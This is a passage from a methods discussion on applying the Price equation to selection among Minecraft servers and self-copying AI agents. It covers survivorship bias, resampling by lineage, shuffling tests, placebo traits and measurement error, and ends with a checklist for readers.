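Zhong and colleagues found positive selection for administrative plugins (a slope of 0.117) and information plugins (0.147). For administrative plugins, the second term was negative (−3.602), which they attribute to "stochastic forces". Neither term differed significantly from zero for communication or economic plugins. These results suggest that servers with more administrative plugins tended to gain players, while administrators tended to reduce the share of such plugins for other reasons. The word "stochastic" is misleading because the second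 term also includes deliberate choices.

Zhong and colleagues got these figures by fitting one line across 23 dates, with the variance of the trait as the predictor. They treated the line's slope as the strength of selection and its intercept as everything else, so the figures are not the terms of the Price equation for any particular month. The method assumes that the slope stayed the same for two years, and they acknowledge that it may have changed when the game's environment did. The intercept of −3.602 can't be an average change in a proportion, so it must be in other units, perhaps percentage points.

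The method also assumes that changes in a server's plugins are unrelated to its growth. But Zhong and colleagues suggest that a growing community may need more administrative rules, in which case the decomposition assigns part of the change to the wrong term. New servers are also a problem, because a server with no players at the first census has no growth factor. The median server lasted nine weeks, so many servers in any month were probably new.

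An analyst with the same data could avoid the fitted line by computing both terms for each of the 22 intervals, with a separate term for new servers. The terms for each interval should then add up to the change observed in that interval.

### Servers that closed within a month

Zhong and colleagues excluded about 220,000 servers that were offline throughout the study, about 70,000 that lasted less than a month and about 75,000 that didn't report their rules in full. These rounded figures would leave only 5,000 of about 370,000 servers, so some must overlap or be wrong. Unlike the servers that were always offline, the short-lived ones belonged to the population, and they made up nearly half of the roughly 150,000 servers that were ever online. Excluding them removes the members with the lowest fitness, which is a form of survivorship bias.

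Suppose 200 servers have equal numbers of players, and half of the servers have a certain rule. Within a month, 80 servers close, 20 with the rule and 60 without it.

| Players on the surviving servers | Selection term, all 200 servers | Selection term, 120 survivors |
|---|---|---|
| No change | +0.167 | 0 |
| Double on servers without the rule | 0 | −0.167 |

In the first row, the rule spreads only because servers that have it are less likely to close, and the filter removes this effect from the estimate completely. In the second row, better survival and slower growth cancel out, but only the slower growth remains after filtering. If administrative plugins helped servers survive their first month, Zhong and colleagues' filter probably made selection for those plugins look weaker than it was. Checking this would require the plugin lists of the excluded servers.

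An exclusion rule avoids this bias if it uses only facts from the first census or earlier. For example, an analyst could require every server to be at least a month old at the first census. This limits the analysis to established servers but keeps all their later closures in the data. Requiring a server to last a month would introduce the bias, because it uses the outcome to decide which servers belong in the population.

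Operators can create the same bias in agent logs by deleting the records of failed agents, building the dataset from a list of agents that are still running, or excluding short-lived agents as tests. An analyst who knows how many agents are missing but not their traits can still calculate limits on the selection term. Suppose two more agents were running at the first census of the eight-agent log, left no copies, and had their records deleted. The selection term is −0.1 if both shared (an original sharing rate of 6/10) and +0.1 if neither did (a rate of 4/10).

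### No multilevel result for deployed agents yet

The Minecraft study has only one level, since it doesn't divide the servers into groups. Searches in December 2026 found no full multilevel Price decomposition of deployed AI agents. Biologists have far more studies to draw on. *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review* (Marín, Clark and colleagues, 2026) covered 280, according to Binghamton University.

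The nearest formal work is *From Firms to Computation* (2025), which adapts the multilevel equation to organizations of people and AI systems. The adapted equation has one between-group term and separate within-group terms for humans and AI. The between-group term weights all groups equally, so an analyst interested in the average agent would have to weight them by size instead.

In experiments with AI, Soubki and colleagues used Price terms to describe responses during training, and Pilgrim and colleagues simulated markets that had no groups.

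### How much could be chance

A log can record everything that happened and still leave the effect of a trait uncertain. Van Veelen (2024), in *The Generalized Price Equation*, gives an example with two parents, one with a certain gene and two offspring, and the other with neither the gene nor any offspring. Regressing offspring number on the gene gives a slope of 2, which describes this population exactly but is hardly evidence that the gene adds two offspring. Similarly, a doctor with complete records of every British baby born over six years with a one-in-a-million disorder would still have too few cases to say much about the next patient's chances.

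Gardner deals with chance by defining fitness as an average over all the outcomes that could have occurred. A log records only one of these outcomes, so an analyst has to estimate how different the others might have been.

One way to get a range for each term is resampling. The analyst draws members from the data at random, with replacement, recomputes the terms, repeats this a few thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results. Drawing single agents makes this range too narrow if the agents are related. In Pilgrim and colleagues' market that charged for tokens, all twenty final agents descended from one founder in eight of the ten runs. Even in the neutral condition, where parents were chosen at random, an average of only 6.7 of the twenty founding lineages remained after 25 rounds. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore treated each run as a single observation.

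An analyst should resample whole lineages, not individual agents. If several lineages share a team or an operator, the analyst should resample whole teams or operators instead. In the eight-agent log, this means drawing two teams with replacement. Half of the resamples contain the same team twice and give a between-group term of zero, while the other half contain both teams and reproduce the original +0.075. Two teams are too few to give a useful range, however many agents they contain.

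A second method is to shuffle fitness, which shows the values the terms take when the trait is unrelated to success. To test the within-group term, the analyst randomly reassigns each team's copy counts among its members. Team A's counts are 3, 3, 3 and 4, and team B's are 1, 2, 2 and 2, so the result depends only on which member of team A gets the 4 and which member of team B gets the 1.

| Who gets the unusual counts | Probability | Within-group term |
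|---|---|---|
| Team A's non-sharer gets the 4 and team B's sharer gets the 1, as in the log | 1/16 | −0.075 |
| Only one of these happens | 6/16 | −0.025 |
| Neither happens | 9/16 | +0.025 |

The result in the log is the most extreme possible, but chance alone would produce it about 6% of the time. To test the between-group term, the analyst shuffles average fitness among teams of equal size. With only two teams, the one with more sharers has the higher average fitness in half the shuffles. If there are five teams with different sharing rates, their fitness ranking matches their sharing ranking in only one of the 120 possible arrangements.

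Shuffling is valid only among members that could plausibly have swapped places. If agents differ in age or operator, the analyst should shuffle within each age group or operator and move related agents together.

When copying is too complicated for a fair shuffle, a simulation can provide the baseline. In *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics*, Gong, Shuai and colleagues (2012) simulated 100 speakers passing two variants of a word to one another. The covariance fluctuated around zero when the variants had equal prestige, and was consistently positive when hearers stored two copies of one variant each time they heard it. Each result is an average of 100 runs. A real log is only one run, so an analyst should compare it with the spread of the simulated runs as well as their average.

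A third method is to run the same calculation on placebo traits, which should have no effect on fitness. In Soubki and colleagues' experiment, the five internal features that did not correlate with correct answers stayed near their original levels overall, although some moved temporarily.

For agents, a harmless feature that copies inherit, such as the wording of a greeting in a startup file, is a better placebo than the last digit of an ID number, which would mainly test the code. An inherited feature spreads along with successful lineages, just as sharing might. Suppose half the founders in one of Pilgrim and colleagues' runs had a harmless phrase in their prompts, and every rewrite kept it. If all the final agents descended from one founder, either all or none of their prompts would contain the phrase. Its frequency would have changed by 0.5 even though the phrase had no effect on fitness.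 A selection term for sharing is therefore persuasive only if it is larger than the terms for most inherited placebos.

### Errors in scores and links

Random errors in a numerical trait score don't bias its covariance with fitness, as long as the errors are unrelated to fitness. Price's split by team is therefore right on average, but regression slopes are biased, and contextual analysis can show a group effect that doesn't exist. Suppose each unit of an agent's own trait adds 2 to its fitness, and its team has no effect. If half the variance in scores within teams is error, the individual slope falls to 1. The averages of large teams contain little error, so the regression gives the team's average score a slope of about 1.

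Classification errors shrink the covariance when the trait is yes-or-no. If a classifier misses 10% of sharers and wrongly flags 5% of non-sharers, and these rates don't depend on fitness, the measured selection term is 85% of its true size. The analyst can estimate the error rates by checking a sample by hand, then divide the measured term by 0.85.

Random errors in the links shrink the selection term too. If 20% of descendants have a randomly chosen ancestor in the log, a true selection term of +0.10 appears as +0.08, and the other +0.02 moves to the transmission term. Real errors are rarely random. For example, a script may record the most popular template as the parent whenever it can't find the actual one. The analyst should repeat the calculation with several plausible sets of links and report how much the terms change.

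Even with excellent records, estimating a single selection term takes a lot of care. Hajduk, Walling and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘algebra of evolution’*, used data on 3,808 nestlings of the superb fairy-wren, an Australian bird, to study whether heavier nestlings were more likely to survive the first four weeks after leaving the nest. They used genetic tests to establish parentage, because 85% of nests contained at least one chick fathered by an outside male. They corrected for a change in 1992, when fieldworkers began weighing all chicks early in the morning, before the chicks had gained weight during the day. They ended the period at four weeks because older birds might leave the area and be mistaken for dead. Their model also allowed for similarities among chicks from the same nest, year or part of the season.

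Heavier nestlings survived more often, with a standardized slope of 0.108 (95% interval 0.036 to 0.187), but the slope for the inherited part of weight was −0.025 (−0.19 to 0.107). Weight and survival rose and fell together within and between years, which suggests that good conditions improved both. The two intervals overlap, so the comparison isn't decisive. Hajduk and colleagues recommend that field biologists estimate selection within one generation before attempting the whole equation. Analysts of AI agents have one advantage, because they can often rerun a saved agent until the error in its score is small.

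### A checklist for readers

- Do the researchers say whether they are describing a change or estimating an effect?
- Did they fix their definitions and exclusion rules before they saw the results?
- Does the first census include members that left no descendants?
- Do both censuses use the same units and the same trait test?
- Do the terms add up to a change that the researchers measured without using the descent links?
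- If they interpret slopes as effects, did they test curves and interactions, and do the slopes hold in another interval?
- How many independent lineages, teams and operators does the log contain?
- Are the terms larger than those for shuffled fitness and inherited placebo traits?
- Do the conclusions hold under other plausible links, trait scores and group labels?
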